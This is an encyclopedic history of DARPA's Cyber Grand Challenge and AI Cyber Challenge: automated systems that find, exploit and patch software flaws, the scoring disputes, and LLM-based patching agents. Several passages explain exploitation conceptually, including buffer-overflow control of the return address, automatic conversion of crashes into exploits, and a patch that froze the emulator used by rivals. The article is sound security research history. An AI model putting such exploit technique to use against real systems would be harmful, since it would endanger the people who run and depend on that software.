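# The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge and the AI Cyber Challenge

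## What the Cyber Grand Challenge asked of its machines

The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) was a hacking competition for computers. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense, announced it in October 2013 and held a qualifying round in June 2015 and the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Each team built a cyber reasoning system (CRS), a program that finds flaws in other software, proves they are real and repairs them without human help. The organisers supplied the software, which no contestant had seen before. Mayhem, a machine from the Pittsburgh startup ForAllSecure, won the final. DARPA later ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC, 2023–2025), whose entrants used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on real open-source code.

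### Why DARPA offered a prize

In 2013 people did nearly all of this work by hand. DARPA's rules for competitors (2014) called it an "artisan process" that could take a skilled analyst weeks or months per problem. Flaws could go unnoticed for much longer. Heartbleed, a bug that left an estimated half a million secure web servers vulnerable to data theft, was not discovered for nearly two and a half years.

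Mike Walker, the program manager who launched the contest, joined DARPA in January 2013. He had worked on "red teams", which attack a client's systems to test them, and had played in hacking contests and written problems for them. The contest followed the model of DARPA's races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007. When DARPA (2013) announced the contest, Walker called those races "the dawn of the self-driving car revolution" and hoped for a similar change in security. A "zero-day" is a flaw that a program's maintainers do not know about. Walker wanted defences so fast that the term would become "zero-second".

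After the qualifier, Walker argued to DARPA (2015) that a prize suits a problem with no clear best approach, because a contest lets people try many at once. A contest also produces a ranking. In slides for prospective competitors, Walker pointed to computer chess, where the first all-computer tournament took place in 1970 and a program beat a grandmaster in 1977. Walker attributed a burst of invention between those years to programmers being able to measure whose machine was stronger.

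Anyone eligible could enter on an open track at their own expense, and DARPA claimed no rights to their code. On a second track, DARPA gave contracts to teams with promising proposals. Prizes were a small part of the budget, which Communications of the ACM put at $55 million. The awards for the final ($2 million, $1 million and $750,000) and for the qualifier totaled about $6.75 million.

DARPA's written vision was of machines that would reason better than human experts, but Walker promised less. In *Machine vs. Machine* (2015), he predicted that the first generation would be unable to compete meaningfully with expert analysts or to defend working networks, just as the vehicles of 2004 had not been ready for the highway. He wrote that they needed "a league of their own". In DARPA's announcement of the result, he described the primary goal as a "clear proof of principle" that defence at machine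 speed was possible.

### Flaws, exploits and two ways of finding them

Suppose a program asks for a visitor's name and sets aside 16 bytes of memory to hold it. The programmer forgot to check the length, so a 40-letter name overwrites adjacent memory. That mistake is a vulnerability called a buffer overflow. The adjacent memory may hold the address of the instruction to run next. An attacker who works out which letters land on that address can replace it and take control of the program. An input that does this is an exploit. The patch is a line of code that rejects names too long for the space.

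In an attack–defence capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, every team runs the same set of flawed programs. A team that discovers a flaw fixes its own copy and uses the flaw to attack everyone else's. Each successful break-in yields a secret string, the "flag", which the team gives to the organisers as evidence. The CGC replaced the flag with a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input or small program that triggered the flaw under the contest's rules. The machines had only binaries, which are compiled programs without the readable source code.

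Fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs to see which make it fail. Starting from "Alice", a fuzzer might try "Alicf", then "AliceAliceAliceAlice", and the second overruns the 16 bytes. The method is crude but very fast. Goodman and Dinaburg (2018) report in *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* that a single process of their fuzzer did about a million runs an hour.

Random inputs rarely pass exact checks. If a program asks for a 32-bit number *x* and continues only when 3*x* + 7 = 3,000,001, a random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions along a chosen path through the program and passes them to a solver, which returns 999,998 at once. Its weakness is the number of paths, which can double with every yes-or-no decision, so thirty decisions in a row can produce more than a billion.

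Several teams therefore combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes a system in which a fuzzer did most of the exploring and a symbolic engine supplied inputs that got past difficult checks. The security company Trail of Bits built a similar loop, in which a typical crashing input began as recorded network traffic and passed through the fuzzer, then a symbolic engine, then the fuzzer again.

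### From a crash to an exploit

A crash is only a hint that an attacker could take control of a program. In the years before the contest, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked on automating the step from crash to control. *AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) presented the first end-to-end system for generating exploits automatically. The system was tested on 14 open-source projects and produced 16 working exploits, two of them for previously unknown flaws. Its main idea was to treat exploitation as a problem in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs.

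*Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) then described a system that did not need source code. This system, an earlier Mayhem than the one that won in 2016, produced a working exploit for every bug it reported, and each exploit opened a command shell on the target. *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (Brooks, 2017) explains how it worked. One part of Mayhem ran the program normally and tracked which data came from the user. When such data reached a branch or a jump, a second part took over and built two logical formulas. The first described the inputs that lead down that path, and the second described the conditions under which an attacker would gain control, so an input that satisfied both was an exploit.

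An engine that follows every path through a program at once must store the state of each, and soon runs out of memory. Following one path at a time avoids this but repeats earlier work. Mayhem combined the two approaches.

By December 2013 Walker thought program analysis was "on the verge of a breakthrough" and ready to leave the laboratory, as InformationWeek's *DARPA Cyber Defense Challenge* reported. The parts existed, but mostly as separate tools for human experts. The contest required them to work together, write patches as well as exploits, and run for a whole day of competition. The last requirement was a serious one for a university laboratory. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), the team's account of Shellphish's machine, discusses at length the gap between research code that works just well enough to publish and a system that must run for ten hours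 without human intervention.

### DECREE, an operating system with seven calls

DARPA made the problem easier in one important respect by reducing the number of system calls, which programs use to have the operating system do anything beyond plain calculation. A symbolic engine cannot simply pass an unknown value to the real operating system, so its builders must write a model of what each call does. Linux has more than 300 system calls, while DECREE, the minimal system that DARPA built for the contest, had seven: end the program, send data, receive data, wait for data, allocate memory, free memory and generate random bytes.

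DECREE had no file storage either. A Linux program may behave differently because of a settings file or data saved by an earlier user. A DECREE service started afresh for each connection and disappeared when the connection closed, so what it did depended on the bytes it received and any random numbers it drew. This made a run far easier to record, replay and alter. Team Shellphish, a finalist, wrote that many of its members considered DECREE the biggest single factor in making the contest possible with existing technology. Full autonomy became feasible in 2016 partly because the machines had to operate in such a simple environment.

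DECREE was also deliberately incompatible with all other software. This let researchers experiment safely and kept the contest fair, since no team could load its machine with knowledge of familiar programs or network protocols. The processor was an ordinary 32-bit Intel design. The challenge authors wrote in C and related languages and planted well-known types of memory-corruption flaws, such as buffer overflows and the use of memory after a program has released it.

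### The challenge programs as a benchmark

Brooks compares the published challenge programs to MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits on which machine-learning researchers long tested their methods. Researchers in binary analysis had no such common test set. They tried their tools on different programs and platforms, so nobody could tell whose technique was better. DARPA planned to release the qualifier's programs with their source code, PoVs, repaired versions, test traffic and scores. After the final, DARPA (2016) also released all the code the machines had produced. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive preserves the record of the final.

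The challenge programs attract researchers because each came with proof of its planted flaws and a way to test its correct behaviour, and real software seldom comes with either. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), the scoring designers' account, reports that each program's author had to deliver a proof of vulnerability (PoV) for every planted flaw and a generator able to produce thousands of tests of correct behaviour.

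Some challenge programs used so little memory that one extra page, the smallest block an operating system allocates, could reduce a patched version's availability score to zero. The organisers therefore padded every program with a PDF file and some code that read through it. Teams found that they could remove the padding, and they used the freed memory for blanket defences, which the scoring designers had hoped to discourage in favour of precise repairs. Every challenge also contained at least one synthetic vulnerability, a flaw planted on purpose, so the machines never had to deal with a program that might have no flaws.

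Contestants disagreed about how much this mattered. Goodman and Dinaburg, of Trail of Bits, insist that the programs were "most certainly real", with complex behaviour and some flaws that the programmers had missed, and report that the vast majority of their system could be reused on Linux. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues expected the prototypes to cope with real-world software about as well as the first desert-racing cars would have coped with a city. The two views are compatible, since the first concerns a bug-finder and the second concerns the full autonomous system. DARPA's later choice gives some support to the second view. *SoK* (2026), a retrospective on AIxCC, lists the move from custom DECREE binaries to real open-source projects in C and Java among the main differences between the two contests.

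### The qualifying event of June 2015

Of 104 registered teams, 28 completed two dry runs and reached the qualifier on 3 June 2015. Their machines had 24 hours to work on 131 programs, whereas human CTF players typically face about ten in 48 hours. Team members could restart a machine that had failed, but could not use anything they learned from the programs. The machines had no live opponent, and any crash caused by memory corruption counted as a proof of vulnerability (PoV).

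According to The Verge's *DARPA's quest for automated bug-hunters is heating up* (2015), 15 of the 28 systems failed catastrophically at the start. DARPA stressed that the teams together had fixed all 590 flaws known to the organisers. The best single team fixed 261, or 44%, a better guide to what one machine could do. Reaching the final was not impossibly hard. Shellphish, a group from the University of California, Santa Barbara, qualified after crashing 42 programs and protecting 49, having started building its system about two and a half weeks before the qualifying round.

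Seven teams qualified for the final. Three had DARPA contracts: ForAllSecure, CodeJitsu from Berkeley, and TECHx, a joint team from the company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia. The other four had entered on the open track: Shellphish, Raytheon's DeepRed, the University of Idaho's two-person CSDS, and disekt, a team of four CTF players from Athens, Georgia.

Four of the seven qualifying teams won prizes at this stage, and the other three, which DARPA was already funding, continued on their contracts. The last version of DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) before the event limited prize money at this stage to open-track finalists, at an expected $750,000 each. Team Shellphish likewise attributes its award to not having had DARPA funding. Some accounts say all seven teams received a $750,000 prize, probably because DARPA promised that sum to "each qualifying team" in its own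 announcement. The confusion is understandable, because DARPA had also planned the funded teams' contracts at $750,000 for each of two phases.

The most instructive failure was Cyberdyne, the Trail of Bits machine. It found flaws in 65 programs, the second-highest total, and successfully patched 94, but finished ninth. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) attributes this result to the patched programs running too slowly.

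Cyberdyne repaired a program by translating it into an intermediate language, adding checks on memory accesses that it could not show to be safe, and translating the result back. This stopped even flaws that the machine had not found, but it used more processor time. DARPA kept its measuring tools secret so that nobody could game them. In the company's own tests, memory seemed to be the bigger problem, so its engineers saved memory even though this made the patched programs slower. By their measurements, even the worst patching method added a median of 33% to processor time, but the official figure was 76%.

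The qualifier's performance score stayed perfect up to 10% overhead and reached zero at 100%. A linear decline between those points would leave about 0.27 of the score at 76% overhead, but the actual score fell faster. Trail of Bits had calculated a total of 106, enough for second place, but received 21.36. Teams could have checked their patches against the official tools at two practice events, but Cyberdyne's patching was not fully working until after the second. Price and colleagues later conceded that the secrecy had led some competitors to model the metrics incorrectly. Cyberdyne's bug-finder still reached the final as part of DeepRed's machine, and Trail of Bits returned for AIxCC with a system called Buttercup.

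### How the final kept score

No procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it is secure. In 2013, Walker asked prospective competitors how a referee could name a winner without a computable test for security. The solution was to have the contestants test one another. In the final, rivals could download every patched program and look for holes, and a patch counted as secure until a rival broke it.

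Price and colleagues multiplied three terms, availability × security × evaluation, so that a machine could not win by excelling at just one. Security alone would have been a poor measure because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. Availability was the worse of two scores, one for how many functional tests the program still passed and one for how little it had slowed down or grown.

| | Qualifier | Final, per service and round |
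|---|---|---|
| Availability | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1, and 0 in the round when a patch is installed |
| Security | 0 if the program blocks none of the organisers' PoVs; otherwise above 1, up to 2 | 1 if any rival's PoV succeeds; otherwise 2 |
| Evaluation | 2 with a working PoV; otherwise 1 | 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals hit, so 1 to 2 |
| Flawed program left alone | 0 | 1 or 2 |

The last row shows the largest change. In the qualifier, the organisers attacked every program with PoVs they knew worked, so a machine that left a flaw in place scored nothing, however many crashes it had found. In the final, only rivals attacked. A machine that did nothing collected 2 points per round for each service that nobody exploited and 1 point for each that was exploited.

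If a service works perfectly, no rival exploits it during the round, and its owner's exploit succeeds against two of the six other teams, then availability is 1, security is 2 and evaluation is 1 + 2/6, or about 1.33. The score is 1 × 2 × (1 + 2/6), or about 2.67.

Installing a patch took the service offline for a round, so the owner scored nothing on it that round. If an owner has no exploits of its own, its evaluation stays at 1, and it earns 2 points a round on a service that nobody attacks and 1 on a service that rivals exploit every round. A flawless patch to the unattacked service loses 2 points and gains nothing. On the exploited service, it loses 1 point but gains 1 in every later round, so the owner recovers the loss after one round back online. Every service stayed in play for at least ten rounds. Over ten rounds, patching in the first round raises the total on the exploited service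 from 10 to 18 and lowers the total on the unattacked one from 20 to 18.

If a flawed patch cut availability to half, the repaired service earned 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1 point a round, no more than the exploited original. An owner with a working exploit also gave up more by patching, because DARPA suspended the owner's attacks on that service while it was offline for the round.

The scoring designers meant the lost round to reflect the real harm of downtime and to discourage constant replacement. It also rewarded waiting to patch. Rivals proved flaws in only 20 of the final's 82 challenge sets, and Price and colleagues concluded that machines would have scored higher by patching only after a successful attack. To do that, a machine had to detect the break-in from network traffic and crash reports.

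## The August 2016 final and Mayhem's match against human teams

The final lasted a little over nine hours. Seven machines stood in racks on a Las Vegas stage, separated by an air gap from the people who had built them. Each machine had 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores. DARPA released 82 challenge sets over 96 rounds, by Lunge Technology's count. Other accounts give 95 rounds, probably because the numbering began at zero. Each machine had to decide for itself what to attack, what to patch and when.

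### How Mechanical Phish found a flaw

Shellphish released all the code for its machine, Mechanical Phish, so outsiders know more about it than about any other finalist. About 70,000 of its roughly 100,000 lines were part of angr, the group's framework for analysing binaries, which can execute programs symbolically.

The bug-finding component, Driller, alternated between angr and American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a free fuzzer. According to Team Shellphish, every finalist used AFL. It records which jumps between blocks of code each input causes. When an input causes a new jump, AFL keeps that input and alters it further, gradually reaching code deeper in the program.

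AFL stalls when a program requires one exact 32-bit value. A close guess causes no new jump, so AFL cannot approach the value gradually. At a million runs an hour, guessing it at random would take about six months on average.

Driller then ran angr, which retraced the path of an input that AFL had kept. At each branch, angr checked whether AFL had already explored the other side. If not, a solver calculated an input that would reach it. Driller passed the new input back to AFL, which explored the code beyond that branch at full speed. Since angr followed only the paths of inputs that AFL had kept, it avoided most of the path explosion that severely limits symbolic execution on its own.

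A program might print a multiplication problem with random numbers, such as "6329*4291", and wait for the product. During fuzzing, Mechanical Phish made the random-number call return constants so that the problem was the same on every run. For the real attack, it included a small solver in the PoV to read the problem and compute the answer.

### From the crash to a PoV, a patch and a submission

In the qualifier, a crash was enough to prove a vulnerability, but the final required one of two stronger proofs. A machine could crash a program with the instruction pointer (the register that holds the address of the next instruction) and one other register set to values agreed with the referee just beforehand. Alternatively, it could make the program reveal four consecutive bytes from a secret page of memory.

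Shoshitaishvili and colleagues illustrate the first kind with a program that reserves 20 bytes for a name. A longer name overwrites the return address, the location where the program continues when the function ends. A component called Rex traced the crashing input with angr and found that the instruction pointer equalled bytes 21 to 24 of the input. Rex then required the first 20 bytes to be a tiny attack program and the next four to be that program's address in memory, so any input that met both conditions was an exploit.

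Rex had a list of such recipes for different types of crash and tried each in turn. A simpler tool changed one input byte at a time and checked which registers changed. It was faster and did not depend on angr. A third tool looked for programs that leaked secret bytes without crashing.

Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 binaries but produced only 15 exploits. A stray line of code caused part of the shortfall by making one tool reject every challenge set with more than one binary. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues also attribute it to the recipes. A human attacker often uses other functions of a program to arrange its memory before triggering the bug, but Mechanical Phish could not plan such a sequence.

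Its patching component, Patcherex, applied the same general defences to every program instead of repairing the specific flaw. One defence scrambled each return address with a random number when a function started and unscrambled it just before the function ended, so an address that an attacker had written in between came out as nonsense. Such checks take time, but most of the binaries had been compiled without optimisation, so Patcherex could offset the delay by removing wasted instructions. The patched programs often ran no slower than the originals.

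Patcherex also added code to sabotage rivals' analysis. One trick froze QEMU, a widely used emulator, and during the final it also froze DARPA's live visualisation.

Mechanical Phish's last step was deciding when to submit a patch. It installed its fastest working patch in the second round that a challenge set was in play, or one round later if it had an exploit ready, so that the exploit could run first. If the referee's feedback showed that a patch had reduced availability too much, the machine restored the original and did not patch it again.

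The team had considered patching only the programs that its own machine could exploit, reasoning that rivals could probably exploit them too. A few hours before the start, it decided to patch everything. It expected rivals to break about 70% of the challenge sets, roughly the share that teams had crashed in the qualifier.

### How Mayhem and Xandra differed

Mayhem also combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports that fuzzing made 67% of Mayhem's discoveries and symbolic execution made 33%. David Brumley, ForAllSecure's chief executive, adds that the split understates the symbolic engine's contribution, because it often reached a promising region of code where the fuzzer then found the bug.

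Mayhem differed more from Mechanical Phish in how it chose patches. It prepared several versions of each program, some with general defences and some with a check at the exact place of a known crash, and tested them all against inputs it had generated from the original. If the best version reduced performance by more than about 5%, Mayhem might keep the flawed original unless it inferred that someone was attacking it. It patched only 10 binaries in the whole final.

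Xandra, built by GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, devoted 80% of its computing power to attack. It specialised in using recorded network traffic. DARPA's test traffic exercised each program thoroughly, but a recording often failed on replay because the program issued a new random login token each time. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* describes how Xandra searched a recording for strings that the server had sent and the user had repeated, then replaced them with strings from the new session. If the altered recording reached new code, Xandra passed it to the other tools.

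To defend a program, Xandra put a one-byte marker at every legitimate destination of a return or computed jump and made the program check for the marker before going there. Jack Davidson, a member of the team, reports in *A League of Extraordinary Machines* (2017) that rivals got past Xandra's defences on only one challenge set, for one round. UVA Today's *UVA Computer Scientists Win $1 Million in National Cybersecurity Challenge* reports that Xandra also found a flaw that DARPA's programmers had not known about.

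### The result

ForAllSecure won $2 million, TECHx $1 million and Shellphish $750,000. The table combines the official scores with Team Shellphish's count of attacks and Davidson's estimate of what each machine gained or lost by defending itself. A flag here is one successful attack on one rival in one round.

| Machine | Team | Score | Challenge sets exploited | Flags captured | Net points from own defences |
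|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 11 | 187 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 4 | 214 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 15 | 402 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | DeepRed | 251,759 | 6 | 265 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 9 | 392 | −17,197 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | 2 | 22 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | disekt | 236,248 | 6 | 210 | −24,690 |

The ranking is a poor guide to hacking skill. Mechanical Phish captured more than twice as many flags as Mayhem, and Jima finished above Crspy with about a tenth as many flags. Patching affected the ranking much more than capturing flags did. Mayhem and Xandra were the only machines whose defences gained them more points than they lost. By Davidson's figures, Mayhem gained about 20,500 points over Mechanical Phish from defence, which is more than the 15,590-point gap between their final scores.

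Mayhem won even though it broke down halfway. In the first 49 rounds, it took 185 of its 187 flags and exploited 10 of its 11 challenge sets. Team Shellphish says Mayhem was offline for most of the second half. According to a separate analysis of the published scores, the outage covered about the last 30 rounds and was caused by slow receipt of data.

This mattered so little because Mayhem led Xandra by about 9,500 points after round 49, according to DARPA's round-by-round scores. In the remaining 46 rounds, Mayhem scored almost exactly what an idle machine would have, but Xandra, which was still working, made up only about 1,500 points.

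An idle machine could keep pace because rivals proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 challenge sets. DARPA multiplied the points by 100, so each service that nobody exploited earned its owner 200 points a round. In a message to the Dailydave security mailing list, Chris (2017) adds that most of the 20 involved stack overflows, the type of flaw in the name example, and that at least five included flaws the challenge writers had not intended. Chris counted only one genuine exploit of the heap, the memory a program requests as it runs. Each challenge set managed its heap with custom code that the machines had never seen.

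Several challenge sets recreated famous bugs, including Heartbleed and the one that the SQL Slammer worm exploited in 2003. Davidson reports that machines found and patched such flaws in under five minutes.

### What Shellphish would have scored

Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 challenge sets, though rivals exploited only 20, and it lost a round's points on a service each time it patched it. It then withdrew 10 patches because they broke the program and 7 because they slowed it too much. A timing bug also made it submit some patches more than once. Team Shellphish estimates that Mechanical Phish lost about 17,000 points from downtime alone.

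The team calculated that Mechanical Phish would have scored 267,065 and taken second place if it had never patched. This assumes that once anyone had exploited a challenge set, Mechanical Phish would have suffered the same exploit in every later round, which is pessimistic because rivals did not always attack everyone. Davidson's estimate supports the result. He says Mechanical Phish lost 12,146 points through its defences, which is close to the 12,613 it would have gained by the team's calculation.

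If it had patched only after launching its own exploit, it would have scored 271,506 and beaten Mayhem by 1,464 points. The team based this calculation on the availability feedback its patches received in the real game. The margin is small, and the calculation assumes that the other six machines would have behaved the same way. Mayhem might also have scored higher without its breakdown.

Two estimates suggest that a machine that did nothing would have come third. Team Shellphish calculated that it would have scored 255,678 points, again treating a challenge set as exploited in every round after the first success. An independent calculation from DARPA's score files gives 258,500, deducting points only in rounds when an exploit worked on at least one opponent and assuming perfect availability. Both estimates could be too high, because a machine with a working exploit may not have used it when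 all its rivals had patched, but an idle machine would still have been vulnerable. Team Shellphish doubts that this happened often, because Mayhem patched so little.

### The argument over the scoring

The contest is open to criticism because doing nothing could win $750,000. An August 2017 message on the same mailing list, *CGC Wrapup Video*, criticized the game for weighting performance so heavily that the scores hid what people most wanted to know, namely which machines could attack and secure which programs.

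The designers, Price and colleagues, wanted results that industry could use, and they argued that many security products had failed in practice because they slowed systems down. They dropped the organisers' own attacks after the qualifier because they expected machines in the final to keep replacing their binaries, and a prepared PoV would probably fail against a changed binary. However, few machines replaced binaries in response to attacks, and Price and colleagues concede that keeping the organisers' PoVs might have given teams more reason to defend and shown their patching more clearly.

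I think the concession answers most of the complaint.

With the organisers' attacks in place, an idle machine would have lost points on all 82 challenge sets, and patching would have been worthwhile far more often.

Measuring availability also caused problems. Before any team could patch a new challenge set, all seven ran the same binary and should have had the same availability. Team Shellphish found that it averaged 0.982 in those first rounds, while CSDS averaged 0.999. Swapping the two teams' luck would have changed their relative scores by about 3.2%, which was more than the gap between second and third place but not enough to move Mayhem out of first.

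In round 39 Mechanical Phish patched one program, and the measured performance of all its other patched programs collapsed. The system then withdrew every patch, and over the next three rounds it scored about 4,900 points less than an idle machine would have. Team Shellphish calls this "cross-talk" in the scoring. Price and colleagues describe what appears to be the same episode as a self-inflicted denial of service, in which one program used so much processor time that it starved the others on the same server.

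### Mayhem against human teams

The next day Mayhem entered the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, the annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. The organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate, had adopted the CGC's format and DECREE binaries that year so that the winning machine could take part. Mayhem's 14 opponents were among the best human teams in the world. One, DEFKOR, included a hacker known as Loki, who had demonstrated new flaws in Chrome, Edge and Safari at a single competition earlier that year.

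Mayhem finished last in both the original and the corrected results. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) gives it a corrected score of 72,047 points, against 73,368 for the team just above it and 113,555 for the winner, PPP, the Carnegie Mellon team that Brumley mentored. During the event, the scoring system had failed to rerun PoVs in the rounds after their submission, contrary to what the organisers had told some teams, so the organisers replayed and rescored the game.

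The organisers say Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game, and Brumley says it was beating some of them on two of the three days. He calls it competitive, while Davidson says human teams beat the machines easily. The small gap at the bottom of the table is weaker evidence for Brumley's view than it seems, because the format rewards any team for keeping its services running, which compresses the scores.

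Brumley gives one example where Mayhem had an advantage. PPP's players suspected that a line of code was vulnerable but could not work out the complicated combination of branches and program state needed to exploit it. Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second. In his view, people are better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack, and machines are better at precision and scale.

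Mechanical Phish also took part, as an assistant to Shellphish, the only team to qualify for both contests. It collected the inputs that Shellphish's human players gave the target programs and used them as starting points for its fuzzer. The players could work out what a program was for and reach functions deep inside it, and the machine then searched the surrounding code for bugs. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from Mechanical Phish building on human input. The team finished tenth.

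## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025

After 2016, DARPA first turned to combining human and automated work. In April 2018 it announced Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS), a planned 42-month program. According to Defense One's *DARPA Wants to Merge Human and Computer Cyber Defenders* (2018), CHESS would build on the Cyber Grand Challenge and on traditional hacking competitions. DARPA's *Applying Computer-Human Collaboration to Accelerate Detection of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2018) explains that automated tools could handle only a few classes of flaw on their own because they missed much of a program's meaning and context. Under CHESS, a tool that got stuck would identify the missing information, present the gap to a person in a form they could address, and use their answer to find the flaw and write a patch. The *ACES Phase 1 Report* describes the challenge sets that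 evaluators built to test the combined system and its separate approaches.

By 2023 large language models could supply some of the knowledge that CHESS had sought from people. Their training data included much public code and documentation, so a model could often infer what a function was meant to do. DARPA returned to fully autonomous systems with AIxCC at DEF CON that August.

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which wanted safer software for hospitals. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI provided computing credits and expertise, and the Linux Foundation and its Open Source Security Foundation advised on the software. Prizes totalled $29.5 million. The White House launched the contest as part of its AI policy. In its summary of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, it promised new tools that would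 build on AIxCC to find and fix flaws in critical software. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the contest continued.

### Real code and no attacks on rivals

The machines received the source code of real C and Java projects, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, instead of DECREE binaries. The organisers planted most of the flaws to prevent language models from reproducing answers from their training data, and modelled them on historical ones.

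The final used the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects. Each project has harnesses, small programs that pass a file of bytes to one part of the code. Compilers add checks called sanitizers, which stop the program when it does something unsafe, such as reading outside its memory. An input that reproducibly crashed a harness counted as a PoV. Unlike the 2016 finalists, the AIxCC machines did not have to write working exploits.

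In a "full scan", the competing systems looked for flaws anywhere in a project, as a developer might want before a release. In a "delta scan", they looked only for flaws that a particular change had introduced or exposed.

The machines worked on the same projects separately and never attacked one another's services, but they still competed indirectly. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) notes that one team's PoV could defeat another team's patch, because a patch had to stop every PoV that any team or the organisers had for that flaw.

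### The semifinal and its two design flaws

Of 42 entrants, seven won $2 million each at the semifinal in August 2024 and went on to the final. To accept the money, they had to agree to release their systems as open-source software. The semifinal used the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database engine SQLite, the automation server Jenkins and the document parser Apache Tika. The organisers had planted 59 synthetic vulnerabilities. DARPA (2024) reports that the systems together found 22 of them (37%) and patched 15 (25%), and also found one real bug in SQLite.

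Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) describes an early rule that gave a patch points only if it accompanied a PoV. A machine that could fix a flaw but not trigger it therefore earned nothing. In the final, the organisers tested patches against every team's PoVs, so a team no longer needed its own. *SoK* identifies another problem, that each project had needed a great deal of separate engineering. The organisers adopted the OSS-Fuzz format to reduce this work.

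### What one flaw was worth

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives up to 2 points for a PoV and 6 for a patch. A machine could also earn 1 point by correctly judging whether an alert from a static-analysis tool, which inspects code without running it, was accurate. The organisers sent 13 such alerts, five of them false. A machine could also submit a "bundle" stating which PoV, patch and alert concerned the same flaw. A correct bundle earned half the value of its PoV and patch, plus 3 points if it included the alert, but a wrong link made the bundle's value negative.

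PoVs, patches and reviews lost value steadily over time, falling to half at the deadline. The multiplier was 0.5 + (time left) / (2 × total time). For a review, the clock started when the alert arrived. Suppose a machine with 12 hours submits a PoV after 3 hours and a patch after 6, correctly judges an alert about the flaw as soon as it arrives, and links all three.

| Submission | Maximum | Points in this example |
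|---|---|---|
| PoV | 2 | 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 |
| Patch | 6 | 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 |
| Review of the alert | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Bundle of all three | 7 | (1.75 + 4.5) / 2 + 3 = 6.125 |
| Total | 16 | 13.375 |

The organisers then multiplied the total for each challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. One wrong patch beside these four correct submissions makes *r* 0.8 and barely reduces the total. Four wrong patches make *r* 0.5 and reduce the total by about 6%, to 12.54. Teams could therefore guess a fair amount and lose few points, but the penalty still determined which team finished second.

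### One flaw through Atlantis

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the South Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH, built a system called Atlantis. Different subteams built its three bug-finders using different methods, so that a fault in one would not stop the others.

In the semifinal, an earlier version of Atlantis found a bug in SQLite, which Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *ATLANTIS*, the team's technical report. SQLite's text search accepts settings as pairs of a name and a value. The code read the list two items at a time without checking that each value was there. If a user wrote `tokenize='trigram case_sensitive'` and left out the 1 or 0 that should follow, the program read past the end of the list and crashed.

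A fuzzer that alters bytes at random would rarely produce this input, because it must be valid database code that names the right option. In the version of Atlantis that ran in the final, one component used a language model to work out and describe a harness's input format, and ordinary code then generated matching inputs. A group of language-model agents traced which functions the harness could reach, picked out suspicious ones and wrote Python scripts to produce inputs for them. Language models are poor at byte-level arithmetic, so scripts suit them better than raw bytes. Atlantis also passed these inputs to its fuzzers, which could sometimes change an input that had narrowly failed into one that caused a crash.

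Atlantis-Multilang, the bug-finder that used language models most heavily, accounted for 84 of the 118 PoVs that passed automatic checks in the final, according to incomplete logs. It was also the most conservatively engineered, because it avoided special changes to how a project compiled.

After a crash, Atlantis reran the input in a copy of the organisers' environment and discarded duplicates by comparing the chain of function calls with those of earlier crashes. It then tested its existing patches against the new PoV. If one of them stopped it, the new PoV probably had the same cause as an earlier one, and no new patch was needed.

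Otherwise the PoV went to eight patching agents, six of the team's own and two free ones, Aider and SWE-agent. Vincent, for instance, first worked out what rules the project's code had to obey, while Prism divided the job among groups of agents for analysis, patching and evaluation. Another agent used a small model that the team had trained to fetch relevant code. Such code had made a large difference in an experiment on Nginx, where 18 of 20 attempted patches compiled when two type definitions were supplied, compared with only 5 without them.

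Atlantis submitted the first patch that compiled, stopped the PoV and passed the available tests, because delays reduced its score. The SQLite patch made the program check whether the value existed and return an error if it did not. The patch took about 15 minutes, including the builds and tests.

The evidence for running so many agents comes from the team's own trials. On a set of 34 flaws, Vincent produced a plausible patch for every one and SWE-agent for only half. On a harder set of 22, Vincent produced plausible patches for 17 and another agent, MultiRetrieval, for 20. Martian did so for only six, but one of those was a flaw that Vincent, MultiRetrieval and Prism had all failed to patch. A patch counted as plausible if it passed automatic checks, so some of these may have been wrong.

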